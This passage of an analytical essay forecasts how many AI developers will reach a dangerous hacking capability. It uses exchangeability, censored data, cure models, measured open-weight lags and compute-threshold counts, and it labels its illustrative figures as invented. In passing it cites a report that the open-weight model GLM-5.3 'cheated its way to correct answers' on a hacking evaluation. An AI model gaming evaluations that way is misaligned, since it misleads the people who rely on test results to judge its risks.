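When developers differ, the forecast depends on which ones are pending. Common causes can make developers' outcomes correlated, even if a forecaster can't tell the developers apart. A laboratory might publish a training method that any well-funded company can follow. Developers might train their models on the outputs of a model that has already crossed, or someone might steal that model's weights and pass them on. A chip shortage, a law or a coordinated pause could instead stop several developers from crossing within the window.

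The plain beta-binomial calculation leaves such events out, but the forecaster can include one by using a mixture. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared event that makes all five pending developers cross, and that otherwise the earlier forecast holds. The forecaster then multiplies each probability in the earlier table by 0.8 and adds 0.2 to the result for five crossings.

| Further crossings | Without a shared event | With a 20% chance of one |
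|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 21.0% |

The mean rises from 1.67 to 2.33, and the chance of five crossings rises from about 1% to 21%. The chance of none falls only from 18% to 14.5%, because the shared event is unlikely and the ordinary forecast still applies when it doesn't happen. The event therefore matters little to an agency that only wants to know whether there will be any further crossings, but the agency with inspectors for three more developers has to account for it, because its chance of having too few rises from 7.7% to 26%.

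If the eleventh developer crosses, the twelfth's chance now rises from 47% to 65%, because the shared event may have happened. If the eleventh doesn't cross, the shared event can't have happened, and the twelfth's chance drops to 31%, as in the plain calculation.

If the event gives each developer an 80% chance of crossing instead of making it certain, the mean number that cross hardly changes, at 2.13, but the chance that all five cross falls from 21% to under 8%. A published method might be usable by most companies but not by one or two, so a forecaster should be slow to assume that a common cause works on every developer.

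Events that prevent crossings can offset events that cause them in the mean, while making the forecast much less certain. With a 20% chance that all five developers cross together, a 20% chance of a pause that stops all five, and a 60% chance that the ordinary forecast applies, the expected number is 2.0, close to the original 1.67. But the chance that either none or all five cross rises from 19% to 52%.

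### Why a common cause need not break exchangeability

If the shared event affects all five pending developers equally, they remain exchangeable, because swapping their names still changes nothing. De Finetti's theorem allows any prior over the crossing rate, as Bernardo and Smith stress, including one with a lump of probability at 100%. A beta distribution can't represent the forecaster's belief, because its curve can peak in the middle or at the ends, but not in both places. The mixture gives four crossings a 5% chance and five crossings a 21% chance, while a beta prior with the same mean and correlation gives each about 15%.

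Seven of the ten known developers didn't cross, so no event that makes every developer cross can have affected them during their windows. The shared event must be one that would affect only the pending developers, such as a method published after the other ten windows closed. Because such an event wouldn't have affected the ten known developers, the forecaster can't learn the 20% from their record. She needs other evidence, such as how often a published method let most of the field reach some earlier capability, or how often governments agreed to a pause and kept to it.

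Some common causes affect the pending developers differently, so the developers are no longer exchangeable. A chip shortage hurts a company that rents its chips more than one that has already bought them, and a national law affects only developers under that country's jurisdiction. In these cases, forecasters need to divide the developers into groups and apply the event only to the groups it would affect.

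Copying can also break the group model. Bernardo and Smith describe two sequences in which every outcome in the second repeats the matching outcome in the first. Suppose two leading developers each have an imitator, and one leader and one imitator have reached the capability. If the forecaster knows only each group's total, partial exchangeability makes the four possible pairings equally likely. But if imitators always copy their own leader's result, two of those pairings are impossible. A forecaster who knows whose outputs a pending developer trains on should therefore consider that leader's outcome as well as the group's total. This example doesn't cover how soon an imitator follows its leader.

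### Exchangeability as a statement of ignorance

Defenders of exchangeability answer many of these objections by saying that the assumption describes a forecaster's knowledge, not the developers themselves. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) presents de Finetti's theorem in this way, as a result about beliefs. Kadane adds that the assumption is no stronger than the conditional independence that classical statisticians readily use.

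*Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that in 1972 Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when records showed that they differed widely. The post explains that exchangeable doesn't mean identical. Known differences can go into the model as predictors, and what remains can be exchangeable.

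A reader of the post calls exchangeability a choice about which information to use. If all you know about a medical trial is that it came from a particular database, it is exchangeable with every other trial there. Once you learn that it is an early-stage trial, it is exchangeable only with the other early-stage ones. This argument works well for an anonymous list but poorly for AI developers, because a forecaster can hardly avoid knowing which companies have the most chips and the best test scores. De Cooman and Quaeghebeur (2009) treat exchangeability as a further assessment beyond ignorance, so claiming ignorance isn't enough to justify it.

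Still, forecasters can know that two developers differ without knowing how much the difference matters, so the objection that they know too much is weaker than it seems. The statistician R. A. Fisher, whom Lindley and Novick quote, accepted that every population contains subgroups with different rates, but required that the forecaster be unable to pick them out. A forecaster may know that one company has twice the staff of another and have no idea whether this raises its chance of crossing by one percentage point or by thirty. Leaving staff out of the model then does little harm to the forecast, and including it would require data she doesn't have.

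For a list of fifteen developers, this favours a compromise in which the forecaster splits them once, by the feature she has the best reason to think important, and treats them as exchangeable within each part. She can pool the parts with little loss of accuracy if the pending developers are the same mixture as the known ones, but not if they are mostly small and the developers that crossed were mostly large, however few data she has. Publishing both forecasts, such as 82% pooled and 42% split, shows readers how much depends on this judgement.

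Another reader of the post raises a harder problem, which is that anyone who assumes exchangeability commits in advance to ignoring any pattern in the order of the outcomes, including patterns nobody thought of. Suppose the ten developers' windows closed one after another. The plain model gives the same forecast whether only the first three developers crossed or only the last three did, though most people would find the second record more alarming. Strictly, a Bayesian who started with the plain model can't respond to that difference without abandoning the model. In practice she should abandon it, and model when developers cross as well as whether they do.

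## Allowing for developers that have not crossed yet

A developer that will cross the threshold next month and one that never will can look the same today. The most common mistake with the five pending developers in the running example is to count them all as failures, which turns the record into three crossings among fifteen developers. Under the uniform prior, this lowers the estimated crossing rate from 4/12, or 0.33, to 4/17, or 0.24. Counting them as failures would be right only if all five windows had closed without a crossing.

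Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before the event has had its full time to happen. A censored developer still provides some evidence, because it has gone a certain time without crossing. Suppose that the window lasts twelve months, that all five pending developers have gone six months without crossing, and that two thirds of the crossings within a window come in its first half. If the crossing rate is θ, the probability that a developer has shown nothing so far is 1 − 2θ/3. The forecaster multiplies the weights from the ten known outcomes by this expression once for each pending developer:

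θ^3 × (1 − θ)^7 × (1 − 2θ/3)^5.

The estimated rate is 0.27, between the two earlier figures. For the second half of the window, the expected number of crossings is 0.57 and the chance of none is 57%. When the window opened, the forecast was 1.67 crossings and an 18% chance of none.

Using only the known outcomes can also bias the estimate, because a crossing is known as soon as it happens but a failure is known only when the window closes. If every developer's window is the same calendar year, the only known outcomes in July are crossings. A forecaster who updated on three crossings and ignored every other developer would estimate a rate of 4/5. The ten developers in the example are a fair record only because all of their windows have closed.

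### Leaving out the leader

Many windows of practical interest start at the first crossing, because people want to know how long they have before other developers follow. The first developer has crossed by definition, so counting it adds no information about how often others follow and makes the estimated rate too high.

If one of the three crossings in the example opened the window, the record for followers is two crossings among nine developers. The estimated rate is then 3/11, or 0.27, instead of 0.33. The expected number of crossings among the five pending developers drops from 1.67 to 1.36, and the chance that none of them crosses rises from 18% to 26%.

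The leader can stay in the record if both the window's start date and the threshold were fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues chose their hacking threshold after Mythos Preview had passed it. A record that starts on 1 January 2026 and uses their threshold therefore still includes one developer that could not have failed to reach it.

### Whether a developer crosses, and when

A single crossing rate is enough when every window has the same length. A regulator who wants forecasts for six months, a year and two years needs a model with two parts. The first is p, the chance that a follower ever crosses. The second is F(t), the share of eventual crossings that come within t months of the leader's, which describes the lag. The chance that a follower has crossed by month t is

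p × F(t).

Medical statisticians use the same structure, which they call a cure model, for illnesses in which some patients never relapse.

The simplest choice for the lag is an exponential distribution, which gives a developer that will eventually cross the same chance of crossing in each month until it does. If the median lag is six months, half of the eventual crossings come in the first six months, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. The table shows the results for five followers that each have a 60% chance of ever crossing. All of these figures are invented.

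| Months since the leader crossed | Expected crossings among five followers | Chance that a follower that has not crossed ever will |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 12 | 2.25 | 27% |
| 24 | 2.81 | 9% |

By six months, 30% of followers have crossed, another 30% will cross later, and 40% never will. By Bayes' rule, a follower that has not crossed by then has a 0.3/0.7, or 43%, chance of crossing later. Six months without a crossing should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate for a follower from 60% to 43%.

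The exponential assumption is crude because it makes crossings most frequent immediately after the leader's, when rivals may not have had time to train anything new. If no rival could cross within three months of the leader and the median lag stayed at six months, the expected number of rivals to have crossed by three months would be zero instead of 0.88. By twelve months it would be 2.6 instead of 2.25.

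The forecaster also doesn't know the median. Suppose it is equally likely to be three months or twelve. The expected number at six months is then 1.56, almost unchanged, but the chance of no crossing rises from 17% to 22%. Treating an estimate of the median as exact makes the forecast too narrow, as it does with the crossing rate.

### Slow followers or no followers

To fit this model to a record, the forecaster assigns each developer that crossed after t months a probability density of p × f(t), where f is the density of the lag. Each developer that had not crossed after c months gets a probability of 1 − p × F(c). The product of these terms measures how well a given p and F fit the record. When the record is short, very different pairs of p and F can fit it almost equally well.

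Suppose that, of the nine followers left after removing the leader, two crossed after two and four months and the other seven had not crossed after twelve. One possibility is that only those two ever cross, with an average lag of three months. Another is that all nine eventually cross but most are slow. In that case, the average lag would be 45 months, because the followers have waited 90 months in total (2 + 4 + 7 × 12) for two crossings.

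The first reading explains the record about twice as well as the second, which is weak evidence, but their forecasts for the second year are very different. The expected number of crossings among the remaining seven developers over the next twelve months is 0.04 if few followers ever cross, and 1.6 if all of them eventually cross but slowly. Averaging the lags of the two developers that crossed would give three months under either reading, because developers that haven't crossed yet have no lag to include.

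Forecasters can't tell from one year of data on nine followers whether those that haven't crossed have stopped or are still on their way. They have to judge that from other evidence, such as how long followers took to reach earlier capabilities.

### Measured lags

Most published measurements compare the best open-weight model with the best closed one. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the open-weight models' average lag at three months on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. When it repeated the measurement for January to May 2026, the average was four months.

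For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the day's gap. The leading model was not significantly better if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons on resampled benchmark scores. Under a stricter rule, which required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months. Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

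A gap measured in this way differs from the lag in reaching a fixed threshold. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a better one replaces it in March, and an open-weight model matches the January one in June. Epoch AI's method gives a gap of three months on the day of the June release, because the January model was the best closed model until March. For a threshold at the January model's level, the lag is five months. The average gap also depends on the wait between good open-weight models, because the measured gap grows every day until the next one appears.

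The closest evidence on a dangerous capability is probably AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, which compares models' release dates. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

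AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence, partly because a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so it seems to have shortened since. But AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Neither open-weight model finished the 32 steps, so for a threshold at that level, both developers' lags were still censored.

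Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind the best models on 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task the best models could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months, so the lag would mean that open models could complete tasks about half as long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result from 16 October 2026 that puts the lag in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months.

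All of these studies follow the best model in a group, and the first of several followers arrives sooner than a typical one, so they don't justify giving each of five pending developers a median lag of about five months. In the forecasting model with a 60% chance of crossing and a median lag of six months, there is an even chance that at least one of the five followers has crossed after 2.1 months. If the first of the five typically took five months, the median for each would be about fourteen months. The studies also leave out closed rivals, which may follow much faster.

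### Anthropic's forecast of six to twelve months

Anthropic made its forecast of "Mythos-class models" at "many other AI companies" when it announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, which 9to5Mac (2026) reported on 2 June 2026. Counting from that date, the 6-to-12-month range began in early December 2026 and ends in early June 2027.

One other company, OpenAI, arguably had such a model before Anthropic published this. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI saw this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to a single model family. GPT-5.5 was still weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but SC Media reported in July that its successor, GPT-5.6, scored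 higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of that skill. OpenAI therefore counts as a follower on both tests, although the date depends on which test the forecaster uses.

Chinese developers of open-weight models took longer. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Drew Dennison, a founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at detecting one kind of flaw. But he said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 later did better than GLM-5.2, but The Decoder reports that it still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation.

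GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is harder to classify. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, and on this test GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by about four months. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

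Other testers put GLM-5.3 further back. It completed three of thirteen simulated attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking skills. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model and followed a progression the company had seen in closed models since GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In a separate test on flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the Chrome browser, so familiarity may have helped there too, though the same would apply to closed models.

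Epoch AI's October estimate doesn't settle whether Z.ai had caught up, because the answer depends on which date we count back from. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from the date Epoch AI published its result instead gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the announcement.

Some companies also made their own claims. According to SC Media, the founder of 360 Security Technology called its Tulongfeng system "China's version of Mythos", and Sakana AI compared its Fugu Ultra with Mythos Preview in engineering, science and reasoning. Fugu Ultra coordinates several models, so if one of those models was already above the threshold, a count of developers able to build the capability should leave Sakana out.

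When the forecast's range opened in December, these tests gave clear evidence that one follower, OpenAI, had crossed and disputable evidence that another, Z.ai, had. Two companies are hardly "many", but Anthropic's forecast still had six months to run, so it had neither failed nor come true. In the invented model, with ten followers instead of five and independent outcomes, the chance that at least five have crossed is 15% after six months and 50% after twelve. A forecast that half of the field will cross in "6 to 12 months" could therefore be quite likely to fail if judged at six months but have an even chance of coming true if judged at twelve.

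A narrower forecast is easier to check. In April, the security executive Alex Stamos gave defenders "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. GLM-5.3 caught up on ExploitBench about two months earlier than he forecast, but Irregular's evidence makes it doubtful that any open-weight model had caught up by October.

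### Why others follow and the leader stays ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use the falling cost of training to explain why some developers reach a capability later than others. Better hardware performs more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each calculation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

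Falling costs have two effects. A given level of performance takes less money, so developers with smaller budgets can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead at the same time (the performance effect). A capability therefore appears first at a large developer and then spreads to smaller ones, while the leaders move on to new capabilities.

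The access effect suggests a formula for the lag. If the cost of reaching the threshold halves every h months, a developer whose budget is 1/r of the leader's gets there after

h × log₂(r) months.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and that every nine months better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition. Together these would halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months. A developer with half the leader's budget would reach it six and a half months after the leader, and one with a tenth of the budget would reach it 22 months after the leader.

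Language-model capabilities have recently spread faster than this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing power as OpenAI's GPT-5, according to a speculative estimate for GPT-5 in Epoch AI's data. If algorithms improved at the image-recognition rate, they would take about 32 months to close that gap. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The scores' margins of error overlap, and public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, but the difference between the predicted and actual lag is large. Algorithms may be improving faster for language models, or followers may be learning from the leaders' published methods and outputs. Either way, computing budgets alone are a poor basis for estimating the lag.

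If the threshold is fixed, such as finishing the 32 steps, the access effect keeps adding developers, and further progress by the leaders doesn't change the count. If the threshold is matching the front runner, the performance effect can keep the count at one or two indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to shrink only where performance approaches a ceiling, as it did in recognising handwritten digits.

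Their basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to improvements, and that each developer uses only what it trains itself. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and now publish less about their methods. Both changes widen the gap between leaders and followers, but only secrecy delays followers in reaching a level that the leader has already passed. Published or stolen weights shorten the delay because they give others the capability without any training. In the lag model, releasing an AI model's weights gives everyone who can run it access within days, but doesn't change the number of developers able to build it.

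### Pauses and withheld releases

An average lag from earlier years is a good guide only while developers train and publish much as they did then. A pause in training delays every developer that observes it. Suppose all five followers in the invented model stop training for three months, beginning three months after the leader crosses. Six months after the leader crosses, they have had only three months of work, so the expected number of crossings is 0.88 instead of 1.5. By twelve months the difference has halved, with 1.94 crossings expected instead of 2.25.

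If a follower has been paused, the fact that it has not crossed yet is weaker evidence that it never will. Without a pause, a follower that has not crossed after six months has a 43% chance of ever crossing. If it was paused for three of those months, the chance is 51%. A forecaster who ignored the pause would wrongly count the paused months as evidence that the follower was unable to cross.

The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses and when. If only the leader pauses, and does so after crossing, followers still reach the fixed threshold when they would have anyway, although the leader's overall lead narrows. If the leader pauses before crossing, rivals may be close behind when it does cross, and the lags from that period will be unusually short. Using those lags to forecast the next capability, if no one pauses, would predict too many early crossings.

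A developer that withholds a model still has the capability, but withholding it changes the dates that outsiders can see. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to it. The public first got a model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan, 2026), nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic must have had the capability for some time before the announcement.

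Z.ai also waited, though more briefly. It published GLM-5.3's scores but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's lag behind Anthropic on ExploitBench was about four months measured between announcements, but less than three months measured from Fable 5's public release to the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

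The relation between the two kinds of lag is simple:

lag in release = lag in reaching the capability + the follower's delay − the leader's delay.

If the leader and its followers delay releases equally, the release dates give the right lag. If the leader starts holding back its models for three months while followers still release theirs at once, a seven-month lag appears to shrink to four, although no developer has become faster. Withholding may also lengthen the real lag, because followers can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

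A forecaster should use the same kind of date for the leader and the followers, and choose it to suit the decision the forecast will inform. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect needs the date when each one had the capability, even if the public never gets the model. For a hospital worried about criminals, the date when a developer publishes the model's weights may matter more, and by that measure Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview.

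## Counting developers and systems that are not yet known

The forecasts so far cover fifteen developers that the forecaster could name. A start-up founded next month, or an established company that nobody thought of as an AI developer, might also train a dangerous model before the window closes. The forecaster can't list these entrants, but she can assign a probability to each possible number of them and assume that each one reaches the capability at the rate she estimated from the record.

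### Adding entrants to the forecast

Suppose that many organisations could enter the field and that each has a small, independent chance of doing so. The number that enter then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which is fixed by its mean. With a mean of λ (lambda), the probability of n entrants is

e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!.

An organisation's chance of entering and then crossing is also small, so the number of entrants that cross has a Poisson distribution too, with a mean of λθ. If the forecaster expects six entrants (another invented figure) and the crossing rate is one third, the mean number of crossings is two, and the chance of none is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If she were certain that exactly six would enter, the chance of none would be 8.8%.

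The rate is uncertain as well. Averaging over the posterior from the ten known developers leaves the expected number of entrants that cross at two but raises the chance that none cross to 17.8%. The entrants share this unknown rate with the five pending developers, so she can't multiply the two groups' chances of no crossing. The chance that nobody else crosses is 5.2%, whereas multiplying would give 3.2%. The agency with inspectors for three more developers is affected most, because its chance of having too few rises from 7.7% to 48%.

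This calculation assumes that entrants are as likely to cross the threshold as the developers in the record, which may overstate their chances. Most new companies start with few chips, and some will enter too late in the window to train anything. At the 12.5% rate estimated earlier for small developers, the expected number of crossings among six entrants would be 0.75, with a 47% chance of none. But newcomers aren't always weak. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 training operations was Grok-3 from xAI, which Kumar and Manning list as a relative newcomer.

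### Why the prior on the number can dominate

The record of ten developers helps to estimate the crossing rate but contains no information about how many companies will enter. That part of the forecast comes from the prior, and two priors with the same mean can give very different forecasts. The table compares the Poisson distribution with a geometric one, in which each number of entrants is 6/7 as likely as the number one lower. Both have a mean of six entrants, and the crossing rate is fixed at one third.

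| Distribution of entrants | No crossing | Four or more | Ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 13.5% | 14% | 0.005% |
| Geometric | 33% | 20% | 1.7% |

The geometric distribution is a reasonable choice for a forecaster who would use a Poisson distribution but doesn't know its mean. It results when her belief about the mean follows an exponential distribution that averages six. Records of past entry would reduce her uncertainty about the mean. If 18 developers in total had entered during three earlier windows of the same length, updating on that record would lower the chance of no crossing from 33% to 15%, provided the pace of entry stays the same.

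A more extreme case comes from a debate about the survival of civilisations. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, ask how likely a civilisation is to get through its early threats and grow to an enormous size. In one version, half of all civilisations survive each threat, but nobody knows how many threats there are. They compare two priors on that number, both with a mean of roughly three. One falls off as steeply as a bell curve, while the other drops by only a quarter with each extra threat. Before any evidence, each gives about a 40% chance of survival. (The paper prints about 80%, which doesn't follow from its own formulas.)

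We were born early in our civilisation's history. If many civilisations survived and grew, most people would be born late, so our early birth suggests that few survive. After updating on this, the chance of survival is 2% under the first prior and 4 in a million under the second.

The gap arises because each extra threat halves the share of survivors, which nearly doubles the probability of the evidence. Under the second prior, each number of threats is only a quarter less likely than the one before, so after the update it is about one and a half times as likely. This continues up to about thirty threats, ten times the number expected under that prior. The bell-curve prior falls too quickly for this to happen.

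Philosophers dispute this use of our own birth as evidence, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about an assumption that would cancel it. The comparison of the priors holds either way. The effect is milder for developers because nothing doubles with each entrant, but ten or more crossings are still over 300 times as likely under the geometric prior as under the Poisson prior.

### Forecasting from a budget of computing power

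A forecaster who knows what entrants would need can estimate how many there will be. Very large training runs need many chips, so the chip supply limits how many of these runs can take place. Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast uses this idea to count models, including ones that nobody had announced.

The analysis uses 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, which covers models that are widely cited or used, cost over $1 million to train, set a new record, or have clear historical importance. It leaves out 2024 because the database was still missing many smaller models from that year.

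Kumar and Manning next project the total computing power used for AI. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Romeo Dean separately forecast that computing power for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning average the two rates, giving Dean's three times the weight, to get 4.1-fold, and add random variation. They assign 40% of each year's total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.

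They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In each past year, the share of compute spent on models no bigger than a fraction x of the largest one was close to

x^k,

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models less than a tenth of the largest model's size use 10% of the compute, and models within a factor of ten of it use the other 90%. In 2023, for example, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and about 90% of the year's compute went to models within a factor of ten of it.

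To turn these fractions into sizes, they need the largest model's share of the year's compute. That share had mostly been between 10% and 50%, and they let it vary from 5% to 50%. The assumed share greatly affects the number of models. In their illustration, there is enough compute for about five average models in each tenfold range of size if the largest model takes 50%, and about 56 if it takes 5%.

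Finally, the program draws models at random within each range until they have used up that range's compute, then counts those above the limit. Kumar and Manning repeat this 1,000 times with different growth rates, values of k and shares for the largest model. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
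|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The count is steadier when the threshold moves with the largest training run. For each year from 2025 to 2028, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and the 90% intervals together span 6 to 35. The count is steady mostly because of the method: if total compute doubles and the largest model's share stays the same, every model in the top range uses twice as much compute, and the number of models in that range doesn't change. The count would fall if one company used far more compute for its largest model than any other company did.

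The intervals don't cover everything that could go wrong. The database misses many smaller models, and by 2028 a model of 10^25 operations will be small. As a possible correction, Kumar and Manning try values of k between 0.5 and 0.7, which give smaller models more of the compute. The median for 2028 jumps from 165 to 359, and even the bottom of the new interval, 205, is above the original median. (They also report two other variants, one with more compute for training and one with k between 0.7 and 0.9. The paper prints identical figures for both, so at least one set must be a mistake.)

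They tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every actual count fell inside its 90% interval. They consider this strong support for the forecast, but it seems weaker to me because they had used those same years to choose the inputs. The test shows that the method can reproduce the data used to build it.

### Epoch AI's scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, first projects the size of the largest training run from spending on hardware, operations per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects the number of notable models each year and spreads them over smaller sizes in the pattern seen since 2010. The number of models is therefore an input, while Kumar and Manning derive it from the compute budget.

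Three scenarios differ in how much developers spend, how many notable models they release, and how many of those models come within a factor of ten of the largest training run.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models near the largest run in 2030 | Above 10^26 by 2027 | Above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | about 30 | 235 |
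| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | about 80 | 528 |

The two forecasts are close at first. For the turn of 2027, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 models above 10^26 operations and Epoch AI's is about 30. A year later, the medians are 47 and about 80, so Epoch AI's is near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. The forecasts also differ on how many models will be at the frontier, with scenarios for 2030 ranging from 3 to 56.

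Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its method on years it had held back. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at several compute levels and was off by 5 on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. This is a fairer test than Kumar and Manning's. Epoch AI also added up the electricity its scenarios would need, found the totals for 2030 too high, and cut the spending in two of the scenarios.

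Its counts leave out many models too. It identified at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had an estimate of their training compute. The gap should be much smaller near the largest training run, where almost every model is expensive enough to count as notable.

### Checking the forecasts in late 2026

Searches found no published count of models above either limit for late 2026. Epoch AI's public list names 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that Epoch AI can't rule out. The list was still online in November 2026, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. A count of 33 at that point fits Kumar and Manning's medians, which rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025. This barely tests their forecast, though, because Epoch AI had already counted about 30 when they published. The 33 also can't be compared with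 their forecast of 77 for the end of 2026, because the list leaves out more than a year of releases.

Even less data is available for the limit of 10^26 operations. Only two systems on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above it, and the estimate for Opus 4 is speculative. Several other entries, including OpenAI's o3, have no numerical estimate.

The forecasters' inputs are easier to check. Dean assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, and multiplied this by 1.5 because AI developers would use a growing share of it. The 2.25 looks about right, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives some support for the 1.5. It puts the yearly growth in spending on compute at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for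 OpenAI, but data from two companies can't show how the whole field's share has changed. There is no sign of a sharp fall in the growth of computing power, which would have undermined both forecasts.

### Which of the limits are law

The limit of 10^25 operations is in force in the European Union, where the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk. The model's provider then has extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties in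 place.

The Commission can change the limit. Experts and EU governments had urged it to, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU also uses a threshold of 10^23 operations to decide whether a model with a wide range of uses counts as general-purpose at all, according to the trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

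The limit of 10^26 operations comes from the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It is unclear whether the department has since formally withdrawn the text. Kumar and Manning's figure of 81 is therefore a forecast of how many large models there will be, and no longer of how many this rule would control. Their other limit, which is set relative to the largest training run, is only a proposal.

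### From large models to capable developers

A forecaster who wants to use these counts has to get from models above a compute limit to developers with a dangerous capability. She can split the number she wants into two parts:

developers above the limit × the share of them with the capability + developers below the limit × the share of them with the capability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 developers have trained a model above the limit and 30% of them have the capability, while 200 have stayed below it and 2% of them have the capability. Then 10 developers have the capability, 6 from the first group and 4 from the second. Of the four numbers used to calculate this total, Kumar and Manning's forecast is relevant only to the number of developers above the limit, and only indirectly.

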